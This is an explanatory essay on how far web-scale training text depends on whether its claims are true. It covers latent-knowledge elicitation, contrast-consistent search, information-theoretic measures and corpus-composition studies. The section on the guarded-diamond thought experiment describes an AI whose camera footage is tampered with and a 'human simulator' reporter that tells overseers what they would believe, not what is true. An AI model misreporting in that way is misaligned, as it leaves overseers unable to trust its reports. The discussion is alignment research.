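# How much of web-scale training text depends on whether its claims are true

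## Why it matters how much text depends on the truth

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developers assemble a pretraining corpus, a body of text that comes largely from the web and usually contains trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They adjust the model until it predicts this text well. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it.

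A model's loss on a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) used the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya." If the model gives "Kenya" a probability of one half, its loss on that token is one bit. If it gives "Kenya" a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about ten bits. The reader pointed out that people care about the country, while the average gives just as much weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

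Nothing in this procedure checks whether Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. The loss compares the model's prediction with what the author wrote, so if the author wrote "Tanzania", then "Tanzania" counts as the correct prediction. People often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the truthful one, as EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes of pretraining in general. False claims can't be identified by their wording either. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly", which are nearly the same string of letters.

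A model can therefore lower its loss by learning facts or by learning what people believe. Both lead to the same predictions about where Nairobi is, because nearly everyone who writes about the city knows its location. The predictions can differ when the topic is a popular misconception, such as the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model might have learned both that the wall is not visible from there and that many people think it is. Only the second helps it predict how an author who believes the myth will finish a sentence about it.

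("Know" and "believe" are loose words to use of a program. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information that a model's weights encode, and that is all the word needs to mean here.)

### When nobody can check the answer

The gap between what a model knows and what it expects people to say becomes a safety problem when people cannot check the model's answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. In some sequences, someone tampers with the camera so that the video shows a diamond that is no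 longer there. To predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out internally that the tampering takes place. The problem is how its owners could get that information out.

The obvious plan is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions using the system's internal information, on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the system's internal information into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. They give identical answers on cases that people judge correctly, so the training data cannot separate them. When people judge a case wrongly, the human simulator matches the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

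Language models seem especially likely to learn something like the human simulator, since they first learn to predict what people say. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) lists as a limitation of its experiments that a model far beyond human ability might imitate its supervisors if naively trained on human judgements, leaving its better knowledge latent. Later training on human ratings does not obviously help. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such training can produce false claims that human raters score highly.

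### Looking for truth without labels

Some researchers have responded with label-free methods, which try to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity without using human judgements about which statements are true. A leading example is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in that space along which true and false statements separate. They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and wrote each one out with the answer "Yes" and again with "No". One version in each pair must be true and the other false, but the method uses no labels showing which is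 which. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations. Then they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". This removes most of the difference caused simply by the two texts ending in different words.

Next they fitted a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. Call its output p for the "Yes" version and q for the "No" version. The fitting minimises

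(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

averaged over all the pairs. The left-hand term penalises a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that fail to add up to one. A probe could satisfy that term by answering 0.5 to everything, so the other term penalises indecision. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for the cat question scores 0.01. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25, and a probe that calls both versions true, at 0.9 each, scores 1.45.

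It is rather surprising that this works at all, but to a fair extent it did. Burns and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets with balanced answers, where guessing would get about half right. Leaving out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe that had access to the correct labels reached 83.7%. (The method has no way to tell which end of its direction means "true". The evaluation took whichever reading scored better, which is a small amount of help from the labels.)

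A further test put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations stayed above 82%. The model's internal state thus seems to have been more accurate than its output. But Burns and colleagues also found that models behaved much the same when the prefix contained correct answers, so the drop may have happened because the prompt was unusual and have little to do with the answers being false.

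### Burns's argument that models will represent truth

A search of this kind finds truth only if the model represents truth. In 2022 Collin Burns, the first author of the paper on the method, gave a reason to expect that it would. True text tends to come with more true text, so a model that registers whether a passage is true so far can better predict what follows, just as a model that registers the angry tone of a review can better predict how the review ends. Because training favours better predictions, a capable enough model may come to represent truth without being explicitly trained to.

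Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned this intuition into something one can calculate with. They call it the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis. If a text asserts that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that recognises the falsehood can raise its probability that the same text will go on to call the Earth flat. In their simplified world each passage states two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose a model has memorised the correct answers and can tell from the opening fact which sort of passage it is reading. When the number of possible answers is large, its saving on the other fact is

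H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is one bit when half the passages are accurate, about 0.08 bits when 99 in 100 are, and zero when all of them are. In a corpus without errors, knowing the facts still helps a great deal in predicting the text, but a separate marker for whether a statement is true doesn't help at all. That marker is what a label-free method is meant to find.

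The hypothesis requires falsehoods to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in 2,913 news articles, pairs of "certain-false" events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the hypothesis less than it appears to, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place therefore counts as certain-false. Model behaviour is better evidence. The probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to the correct answer was about four and a half times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

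None of this separates truth from common opinion. In the simplified world, the "true" answer is by definition the one that appears most often in training. Burns acknowledged this problem. He guessed that the models of 2022 had one truth-like feature meaning roughly "what a human would say is true", where a truth-like feature is anything a model represents that behaves like truth under logical tests, for instance by taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a hint that models represent more than common opinion, because a probe for what people of a past era believed pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to that of a truth probe. But the truth probe could still be tracking what people believe today.

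Burns extends the argument to models that surpass people. If a text lists very hard questions that the model can answer and no person can, each with its correct answer, a good predictor should continue the list with more correct answers. To do so, it has to register that the earlier answers were right. A feature for "what a human would say" would not help, because a human would not know the answers. Burns put the chance that such models will represent truth at about 75 to 80%, but much of that estimate depended on allowing that someone might first have to prompt the model suitably or change its training.

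The step is plausible, but no such list exists. Training can reward a skill only on text that exists, and people rarely write down answers that nobody knows. There are partial exceptions, such as Yudkowsky's example of a table that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Its author only had to multiply, but anyone predicting the table from left to right has to factorise the product.

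Burns also expected a model to have only a few truth-like features, among them "this is true" and "a human would say this". One could then find them all and identify the right one, again by using questions that humans can't answer. The human feature should stay near 50/50 on these questions, while the model's own should be confident. But there may be many such features. Suppose a model stored 100 unrelated facts along 100 separate axes. Any choice of sign for each fact would give a direction that assigns opposite values to each fact and its negation, so there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) truth-like directions. Real models are unlikely to be so tidy, but they might well store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, and combinations of groups would pass the same test.

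Burns himself had two serious worries. First, a model may never evaluate whether a given sentence is true. It could have excellent knowledge that it does not connect to language, like the game-playing program MuZero, which has superhuman knowledge of its games but produces no sentences about them. The paper by Burns and colleagues also says that the model must be able to evaluate the truth of an input and must actually do so. Second, the search might find what humans believe instead of what is true. A model that still predicts human text will presumably still represent what humans would say, and that representation also passes the logical tests. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method's formula perfectly, and Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may stand out more than truth.

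### What the share of text has to do with it

Both worries depend on which representations help a model predict the corpus. If authors' beliefs always matched the facts, a single feature for "people would say this" could be enough, and training would not favor a separate one for truth. A separate representation of truth improves prediction only on tokens where the fact still helps after the model has taken the author's beliefs into account, a condition that needs a more careful definition. An automatic weather station's log is a simple case, because the temperature determines the digits and no author's opinion affects them.

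The amount of text that depends on the truth matters because models have limited capacity. Jan Kulveit, replying to Yudkowsky, objected that one can infer little about what a model will learn from what would lower its loss in principle, since a bounded system has to use its resources where they reduce prediction error most. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or whether predicting what a person would say is how it does that thinking. If a model gets its answers by copying human steps of reasoning, its knowledge will be hard to separate from its model of human opinion. The more text there is that can't be predicted from human opinion, the stronger the pressure on the model to keep the two separate.

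The pressure could exist even if the share were small. For example, if the share were one token in ten thousand, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would still contain a billion of them. Developers can also alter the share, since they choose what goes into the corpus. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that training on text alone does not make truth the standard by which a model's internal states are correct, but that training on text selected for its truthfulness might. Selecting text this way would make "what the text would say" a better guide to the facts. It would also remove many of the passages where belief differs from fact, and so remove some of the reward for distinguishing the two.

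## What it means for the next token to depend on a fact

A fact usually reaches the page through somebody's mind. Write F for the fact, B for what the author believes about it, and T for the text the author writes. The usual route is

F → B → T

where each arrow means that the thing on the left helps to cause the thing on the right. Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, so atlases print this, so a travel writer believes it, so the word after "the capital of" is "Kenya". Either arrow can fail. The writer may have picked up a wrong answer, or may know the right one and write something else.

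Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, borrowed a scheme from philosophy in which an agent has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate, and then produces an utterance. On this view, a training corpus is a large collection of utterances by people who disagree with one another. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, asked when the frequencies in such text would match the frequencies of events in the world. They found that the two match if the writers' beliefs are correct and the writers report them faithfully.

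Faithful reporting is a stronger condition than honesty. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and everyone knows this. People who watch the tosses and report every result will write "heads" 60% of the time. People who have to guess each toss beforehand will write "heads" every time, because that is their best guess, although none of them has a false belief or tells a lie. Authors also leave out what they consider obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

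Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, modeled speakers' beliefs but not the actual world. Each speaker has a belief state, a description of the world as that speaker believes it to be. The simplest kind of speaker chooses at random among the sentences that are true in that state. They proved that a perfect statistical model of these speakers' text would reveal which sentences follow from which. Someone who has just said "John has three cats" is exactly as likely to say "John has at least two cats" next as to repeat the original sentence, because anyone who believes the first sentence must believe the second. But someone who has just said "John has at least two cats" is less likely to say "John has three cats" next than to repeat the original sentence, because they may think John has exactly two.

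The proof holds regardless of how many cats John actually has. Merrill and colleagues note that their assumptions allow false sentences, because speakers only have to believe what they say. So a perfect model of this text could learn what every sentence implies and how many people hold each belief, yet still be unable to distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

### Measuring the dependence in bits

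Information theory gives a way to measure how much the fact helps. Let H(T) be the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve on T, given the text that comes before it, and let H(T|F) be the lowest it could achieve if someone also told it the fact. The mutual information between text and fact is the difference:

I(T;F) = H(T) − H(T|F)

The other quantity asks what the fact adds for a predictor that already knows the author's belief:

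I(T;F|B) = H(T|B) − H(T|B,F)

To see how far apart these can be, take a question with a yes-or-no answer, where both answers are equally likely beforehand. Authors are right 95% of the time and always write what they believe. A predictor that knows nothing about the question loses one bit on each answer. A predictor that knows the fact gives the true answer a probability of 0.95. It loses only 0.07 bits when the author is right but 4.32 bits when the author is wrong, and the average is H(0.05), or about 0.29 bits, where H of a number is the yes-or-no entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Therefore

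I(T;F) = 1 − H(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits.

The author always writes down their belief B, so a predictor that knows B can predict the token T with no loss. Knowing the fact F as well can't improve the prediction, so I(T;F|B) = 0.

I(T;F|B) is zero even if the authors are not always sincere. Suppose that one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the fact, they write the opposite of what they believe. The text then agrees with the fact 86% of the time, and I(T;F) falls to about 0.42 bits. Even the belief now gives only 0.53 bits of information about the text. But I(T;F|B) is still zero, because knowing the fact doesn't help anyone guess when an author will misreport a belief. In any chain of this form, the fact gives no more information about the text than the belief does, and none once the belief is known. I(T;F|B) can be positive only if the fact has some route to the text that does not pass through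 the belief.

A token belongs to the truth-linked share of a corpus if knowing some fact makes it easier to predict, meaning that I(T;F) is above zero. It belongs to the belief-independent share if the fact still helps after the belief is known, meaning that I(T;F|B) is above zero. In the example, every answer is truth-linked and none is belief-independent. A corpus could therefore be full of truth-linked tokens, and a model might still predict them no better by distinguishing the facts from what people think.

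Both shares count tokens equally, regardless of how many bits knowing the fact would save in predicting each one. They also depend on what comes earlier in the document. If an author has already written that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a predictor can use that sentence to guess what the author will write two paragraphs later, and whether the wall really is visible hardly matters.

### The fact as a common cause

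An obvious objection to giving I(T;F|B) so much weight is that it describes a predictor that knows the author's beliefs, and no language model knows them. Merrill and colleagues argue formally that because belief states are missing from the training data, a model can learn only the average over all the beliefs the writers might hold. But the model does have text by a great many writers, and the same fact influences what they all believe. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes a similar idea to Andreas, who treats a training set as evidence about the system of causes that produced it. If ten thousand people write that Nairobi is in Kenya because it is in Kenya, a model can predict all ten thousand statements by storing that one fact.

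Storing the fact does save bits, which is why I(T;F) was 0.71 in the example. But a model could save the same bits by storing Q, the proportion of authors who give each answer. If the model knows nothing else about an author, Q is the best guide to what they will write, and a model that has Q gains nothing from F. The chain is F → Q → T, with the opinion of the whole population replacing the individual's belief. Whether knowing the truth helps predict the text more than knowing common opinion then depends on how often the two differ, which depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

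Suppose first that authors make mistakes independently, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The majority of three authors is then wrong about 0.7% of the time, the majority of five about 0.1% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 4 times in 100 billion. So for any question that comes up often in a corpus, the true answer is also the answer most people give, and the text contains almost nothing that could teach a model to distinguish the two.

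Rarely discussed facts are a partial exception. If only one earlier author has answered the question, a predictor that relies on that answer will lose about 0.45 bits on the next author's answer, compared with 0.29 for a predictor given the fact. So a model that could infer the fact from other things it has learned would lose about 0.17 fewer bits than one that had only the earlier answer.

Knowing the truth can make predictions worse when many authors share the same error. If 80% of the authors who mention a myth believe it, a predictor that knows this proportion loses 0.72 bits per answer. A predictor that knows the truth, and expects authors to be right 95% of the time because they usually are on other subjects, loses about 3.5 bits. It would lose only 1 bit by giving both answers equal probability. Knowing the truth stops hurting its predictions only once it learns how many people are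 wrong about this question, and by then it has Q.

Wagner and Abend give the example of the shape of the Earth. They take figures from a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80% held that the Earth is round and 10% that it is flat, with the rest unsure. As they argue, a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10% because a tenth of people believe in it. But if a tenth of the people who write on the question say that it is flat, 10% is exactly the probability that minimises the loss. (The writers needn't match the survey, of course. People who think the Earth is round don't often feel the need to say so.)

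Real errors are probably less independent than they look, even on dull subjects, because authors copy from one another. If a clerk enters the wrong year in a parish register, the biographer who consults the register repeats it, and so does everyone who consults the biography. The repeated error is then statistically similar to a popular myth. Researchers can also put both independent and shared errors into training text on purpose. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) paired correct solutions to mathematical problems with either random mistakes or the output of a single false rule.

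### When authors differ in reliability

So far, the model has had no information about the author. In practice, the earlier part of a document usually provides some, and then the truth can be more useful for predicting the next token than the majority opinion on each question.

Suppose 100 authors each write about one topic and then a second. Forty are careful and get both right. Of the 60 careless authors, half happen to be right about the first topic, but all repeat a popular myth about the second. So 70 of the 100 are right about the first topic and only 40 about the second. A predictor that uses only the 60–40 split in favor of the myth has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the second topic.

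A second predictor has the true answers to both topics and uses the fact that reliability tends to persist. An author who gets the opening topic wrong must be careless and will repeat the myth, so the loss is zero for these 30 of the 100 authors. Of the 70 who get it right, 40 are careful, so the loss for each is 0.99 bits. The average over all 100 is 0.69 bits, a saving of 0.28. The predictor has to track whether an author is right, because that is what carries over from one topic to the other. Tracking conformity would give worse predictions, since authors who side with the majority on the opening topic are more likely to depart from it on the later one.

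This is the mechanism behind Burns's argument that models will come to represent truth. Ravfogel and colleagues studied a version of it in which the false answers are random. When 99% of the passages were true, their model learned the individual facts within about 1,000 batches but began to mark passages as true or false only after about 7,500. Once the model could read the context freely, the marking did not appear if every passage was true. The researchers acknowledge that real false claims, unlike those in their data, are not drawn uniformly from the possible answers, so their data contains no popular myths.

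A model could also save the 0.28 bits by using a table of how often each answer on one topic occurs with each answer on the other, without marking any answer as true. But 1,000 topics would require tables for 499,500 pairs, while marking one answer per topic takes only 1,000 marks. Limited capacity therefore favors the marks. In the example, the marked answers are the true ones, but they could equally be described as "what the careful people say", and on text like this both descriptions always fit the same answers.

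A language model can learn what different authors believe without determining whether those beliefs are true. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by a committee whose members hold incompatible views. A third of them believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labels showing who wrote them. A linear formula could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the propositions it produced belonged to that type. The model learned these differences even though nothing in the imagined world makes either set of propositions true.

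In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that sources of truthful text tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model can group them into a "truthful persona". They tested this with invented arithmetic in which each operator had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose at random which one to call true. In the training data, some agents, each identified by its own token, used the true interpretations at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20% of the time. The model then had to complete equations in which an agent used an operator it had not used in the training data.

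When the training data contained a group of agents who were truthful about every operator, the model gave true answers for a new truthful agent and false ones for a new untruthful agent. When each agent was instead truthful about its own mixture of operators, the model gave false answers for the most truthful new agent, because the familiar agent that most resembled it was untruthful about the missing operator. Joshi and colleagues also found that the model computed both answers whichever agent it was imitating. For the least truthful agent, probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%, compared with 48% and 25% for probes of the answers to unrelated operations.

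This is fairly good evidence that a model will use a general marker of reliability if its data supports one, and that it can represent the true answer internally while writing the false one. It is much weaker evidence about truth, because the experimenters assigned "true" and "false" at random, and the true interpretations differed from the false ones only in which group of agents used them. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features define the persona in real models, or whether those features have more than an accidental connection with truth. They also assumed that true and false answers are equally easy to compute. If one is harder to compute in real text, a model's tendency to produce one rather than the other might have nothing to do with who wrote what.

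### Changing the fact and keeping the belief

Text can separate the truth from what any group of people thinks only if the fact affects the text in some way other than through the author's beliefs. The test is whether the text would have been different if the fact had been different but the author's beliefs had stayed the same.

A birth date fails the test. A biographer writes that Charles Darwin was born in 1809. If Darwin had been born in 1810 but the biographer still believed 1809, the biographer would still write 1809. The year is truth-linked because, if Darwin had been born in 1810, the records would very likely show it and the biographer would believe 1810 instead. But that link depends entirely on the biographer's belief, which the test holds fixed.

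With a popular myth, even the writer's belief depends only weakly on the fact. People who believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon have not looked from there, and they would write the same sentence for the same reasons if it really were visible. Some of the people who correct the myth, however, rely on calculations or astronauts' reports. Text on the subject as a whole therefore depends to some extent on whether the claim is true, almost entirely because of the people who correct it.

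Lies are a harder case. Suppose someone selling a car knows it has been in a crash but advertises it as accident-free. If the car's history were different but the seller's belief were the same, the advertisement would not change, so the lie fails the test as well. But if the car had never crashed, and the seller knew that, the advertisement would still have said "accident-free", truthfully. For a seller like this, neither the fact nor the belief predicts the words. The wish to sell the car does, which is why Andreas's scheme needs desires as well as beliefs. Without information about the author's motives, the fact may seem to help a predictor when it is only standing in for them. A liar who always wrote the opposite of the truth would be different, because anyone who knew the facts and the habit could predict the words.

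The digits in an automatic thermometer's log depend on the temperature. If it had been three degrees warmer, the digits would have been different, whatever the thermometer's owner believed. Suppose that someone who has seen the forecast and knows everything the owner thinks about the weather still considers eight whole-degree readings equally likely. Knowing the actual temperature would save this person three bits in predicting the reading. The thermometer doesn't have to be accurate. If it always reads two degrees too high, knowing the temperature saves just as many bits once the predictor has learned the offset, but if it is stuck at 20, knowing the temperature saves none, even on days when it is 20 degrees. Andreas mentions in a footnote that training corpora include text from automated processes with no intention behind it, and such text is the clearest place to look for facts that affect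 text without passing through anyone's beliefs.

The same contrast appears in the thought experiment about the guarded diamond, although Christiano and colleagues do not put it this way. Tampering changes the footage that the predictor learns from, whatever people believe. It can change the labels that the reporter learns from only by changing what people conclude, so I(T;F|B) is zero for the labels, and the human simulator can fit them perfectly. Christiano and colleagues think training might still produce an honest reporter despite a few mistaken labels, if something else about the training favoured one. For example, if 10,000 labels were enough to train an honest reporter, they expect the training to tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000. A language model learns from both kinds of data, but most of what people write is more like the labels than the footage.

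How much text passes the test depends on when the belief is held fixed. Suppose a person reads 21 degrees on a thermometer and types the number into a weather diary. If we hold fixed what the person believes while typing, a different temperature wouldn't change the entry, so it fails the test. If we hold fixed only what the person believed before looking, a different temperature would change the entry, so it passes. The same goes for a report of a football match, or a laboratory result that surprised the scientists who wrote it up. The first, stricter version admits only text that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as instrument logs and program output. The second also admits much of what people write just after an observation has corrected their beliefs. It is arguably closer to a language model's position, because the model has to predict the diary entry from earlier pages, which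 can show only what the person believed when writing them. Anyone estimating the belief-independent share of text has to choose between the two versions.

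## How much web text makes claims about the world

A pretraining corpus contains encyclopedia entries, poems, login pages and advertisements. Facts affect this text mostly through factual claims, which are statements about the real world that are true or false regardless of who makes them. "The museum opened in 1852" is a factual claim even if the museum opened in 1853, while "Come and visit our museum!" isn't one. Text without claims can also depend on facts, since a museum that has closed is unlikely to publish an invitation to visit. But researchers have come closer to counting claims than to measuring this other kind of dependence.

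Some researchers sort whole corpora by kind of page, which covers billions of pages but gives little information about the sentences on them. Others label a few thousand sentences one by one, nearly always from the news. An estimate for the whole web has to combine the two methods, with some guesswork for the kinds of page where nobody has labelled any sentences.

### How a corpus gets its labels

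Most open research on language models uses pages from Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web. The pages aren't labelled by type, so Wettig, Lo and colleagues built a tool called WebOrganizer to sort them, described in *Organize the Web* (2025). They defined 24 formats, such as "news article" and "user review", and gave the definitions to a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, along with the text and address of a page. The model chose the single format that fitted best. Such models can favour options in certain positions in a list, so the researchers shuffled the definitions for every page.

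Running such a large model on a whole corpus would cost far too much, so the researchers ran it on 100,000 pages and used its labels to train a classifier nearly 3,000 times smaller. They first trained the classifier on about a million pages labelled by a cheaper model, then on 80,000 of the pages labelled by the large model, keeping the other 20,000 for checking. Finally, they used the classifier to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

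In the check, the classifier chose the same format as the large model 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format on which it did worst. These figures slightly overstate how well the classifier does, because they cover only the 79% of pages for which the large model gave one format a probability of at least 75%, which leaves out the pages that were hardest to place. They also measure only agreement with the large model, so if the large model mistakes a company's promotional article for news and the classifier does too, that counts as a success. The large model itself repeated its choice on only 97% of these easier pages when the researchers changed the random order of the definitions and examples.

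None of this compares the labels with human judgement. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) came closer. The researchers labelled 23.6 billion pages in a similar way, using WebOrganizer's formats among other categories. They also asked six people to label 1,150 pages by subject, format, depth of reasoning and educational level, with three people labelling each half. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Averaged over the four categories, pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54. A person paired with one of two large models scored between 0.48 and 0.74, and the two models scored 0.81 with each other.

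On average, each of the six people agreed more with the models than with the other people. Perhaps the models usually choose the label most people would choose, while each person departs from it in a different way. The two models may also share tendencies that no person has. In either case, the "correct format" of a page is fairly loosely defined, and a figure like 91.8% can't mean that nine labels in ten are right in an absolute sense.

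People agree more when there are fewer categories. *Babbar26 main × genre* (Bournonville, Levy and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,111 web pages into five types by layout. Two sets of annotations agreed on 84.5% of the pages at first, and on 97.1% after the researchers wrote extra rules for ambiguous cases and reviewed the pages again. The paper cites lower agreement for older schemes with more categories, including 0.53 (on a scale similar to kappa) for a scheme with 56 categories and 0.66 for the same scheme's eight main categories. The shares of broad groups of formats are therefore more trustworthy than the share of any one format.

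Much of the web isn't prose. Only 28% of the same pages had a continuous block of text at their centre, and slightly more were lists or grids of items. The main content made up about a fifth of the average page's text, and the rest was menus, advertisements and other material around it. Corpus builders use software to remove most of this surrounding text before training, though Hojel and colleagues still needed a label for pages where menus and footers remained.

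### What kinds of page there are

The corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled began as 1.64 trillion tokens of raw web text. Removing junk with simple rules and then removing duplicates cut it by 88%. It is "unfiltered" only in that no quality classifier had yet picked out the better pages, a step that changes the mixture considerably. The table gives each format's share of this corpus, using Wettig and colleagues' percentages. The division into three groups is this reference's own.

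| Group | Formats, with their share of the corpus | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly factual | News articles 9.0%, nonfiction writing 6.6%, knowledge articles 3.6%, tutorials 3.6%, organisational news 3.4%, academic writing 2.7%, structured data 2.1%, organisations' "about" pages 1.7%, Q&A forums 0.8%, customer support 0.8%, documentation 0.6%, FAQs 0.4% | about 35% |
| Mixed | Personal blogs 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, comment sections 8.3%, content listings 7.9%, listicles 3.1%, audio transcripts 2.5%, user reviews 1.9%, personal "about" pages 1.1%, legal notices 0.6% | about 60% |
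| Mostly not factual | Spam and advertisements 2.2%, creative writing 1.9%, truncated pages 0.9% | about 5% |

Knowledge articles, the format that includes Wikipedia, make up 3.6% of the corpus, less than a sixth of the share of personal blogs, though they are probably what most people imagine when they hear that a model learned its facts from the web. Fiction, poetry and song lyrics account for even less. If much of the web makes no claims about the world, it is mainly because people are chatting, selling, advising and giving opinions, and only slightly because they are making things up for entertainment.

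Some of the placements are debatable. Nonfiction writing includes editorials and memoirs as well as long reports. Tutorials convey facts about how to do things but consist largely of instructions. An organisation's "about" page can read like an encyclopedia entry, but Wettig and colleagues warn that nobody has verified it and that it may contain self-promotion. That is a reason to doubt the page's accuracy, but it still makes claims about the world.

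WebOrganizer also assigns each page one of 24 topics, but topic would not have been a good substitute for format because the two are only weakly related. Their normalised mutual information is about 0.10, on a scale from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for interchangeable ones. A page about health could be a clinical trial, someone's diet diary or an advertisement for vitamins.

### Other ways of dividing up the web

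Linguists have long sorted texts by register, a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as giving a speech or writing a review. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of tokens in each register in the English part of HPLT v2, a large web corpus whose builders had removed little besides duplicates.

| Register | Typical text | Tokens (billions) |
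|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Text translated by software | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
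| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

The narrative register includes 404 billion tokens of news. News, informational description and instructions together make up about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 42% of the total for all nine registers. This share is a little higher than the 35% in the mainly factual group of WebOrganizer formats. Poems and lyrics are again a tiny fraction.

The agreement is encouraging, but the 42% is a rough figure. A page in this scheme can have several registers or none, so the nine counts may not add up to the size of the corpus. The counts also evidently don't all follow the same rule, since "description of a thing or person" is supposed to be a subdivision of informational description but has more tokens (781 billion, against 695 billion).

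The registers also distinguish opinion and machine translation, which WebOrganizer's formats do not separate from other text. Opinion makes up about 15% of the total, and WebOrganizer spreads it among blogs, comments, reviews and editorials. Machine translation makes up about 11%. A factual claim is still a factual claim after translation, although the software may have changed its meaning.

Commercial text is harder to classify. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents for 18 properties, including commercial bias, which is how much commercial interests affect a document's objectivity. They used the models to label 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, another web corpus. Even the "high" tier contained documents with heavy commercial bias and some that were pure marketing. Idahl and colleagues checked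 the labels against another model, Gemini-3-Pro, and not against people, which is a weakness similar to WebOrganizer's. But marketing is not hard to recognise, and its presence in the better tiers suggests that commercial pages are a lasting part of training text.

A product page typically mixes specifications with praise. "Weighs 1.2 kg" and "made in Portugal" are factual claims, but nobody would try to check "the only kettle you'll ever need". As with the false car advertisement, the wish to sell may predict such praise better than the facts do. Product pages therefore belong in the mixed group, although some are little more than tables of measurements. Their share probably also depends on the language, because commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most across the six European languages that Idahl and colleagues compared.

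A page's format is, on average, a weak guide to its narrative content. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. They used 12 features, such as how firmly a passage places the reader in a particular time or how central a character's emotions are, and labelled the documents with WebOrganizer's formats. Within a single format, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.89 times that of the whole sample. Squaring this gives about 0.79, so knowing the format removes only around a fifth of the variance. Technical documentation was more uniform, at 0.31, but creative writing was as varied as the whole sample.

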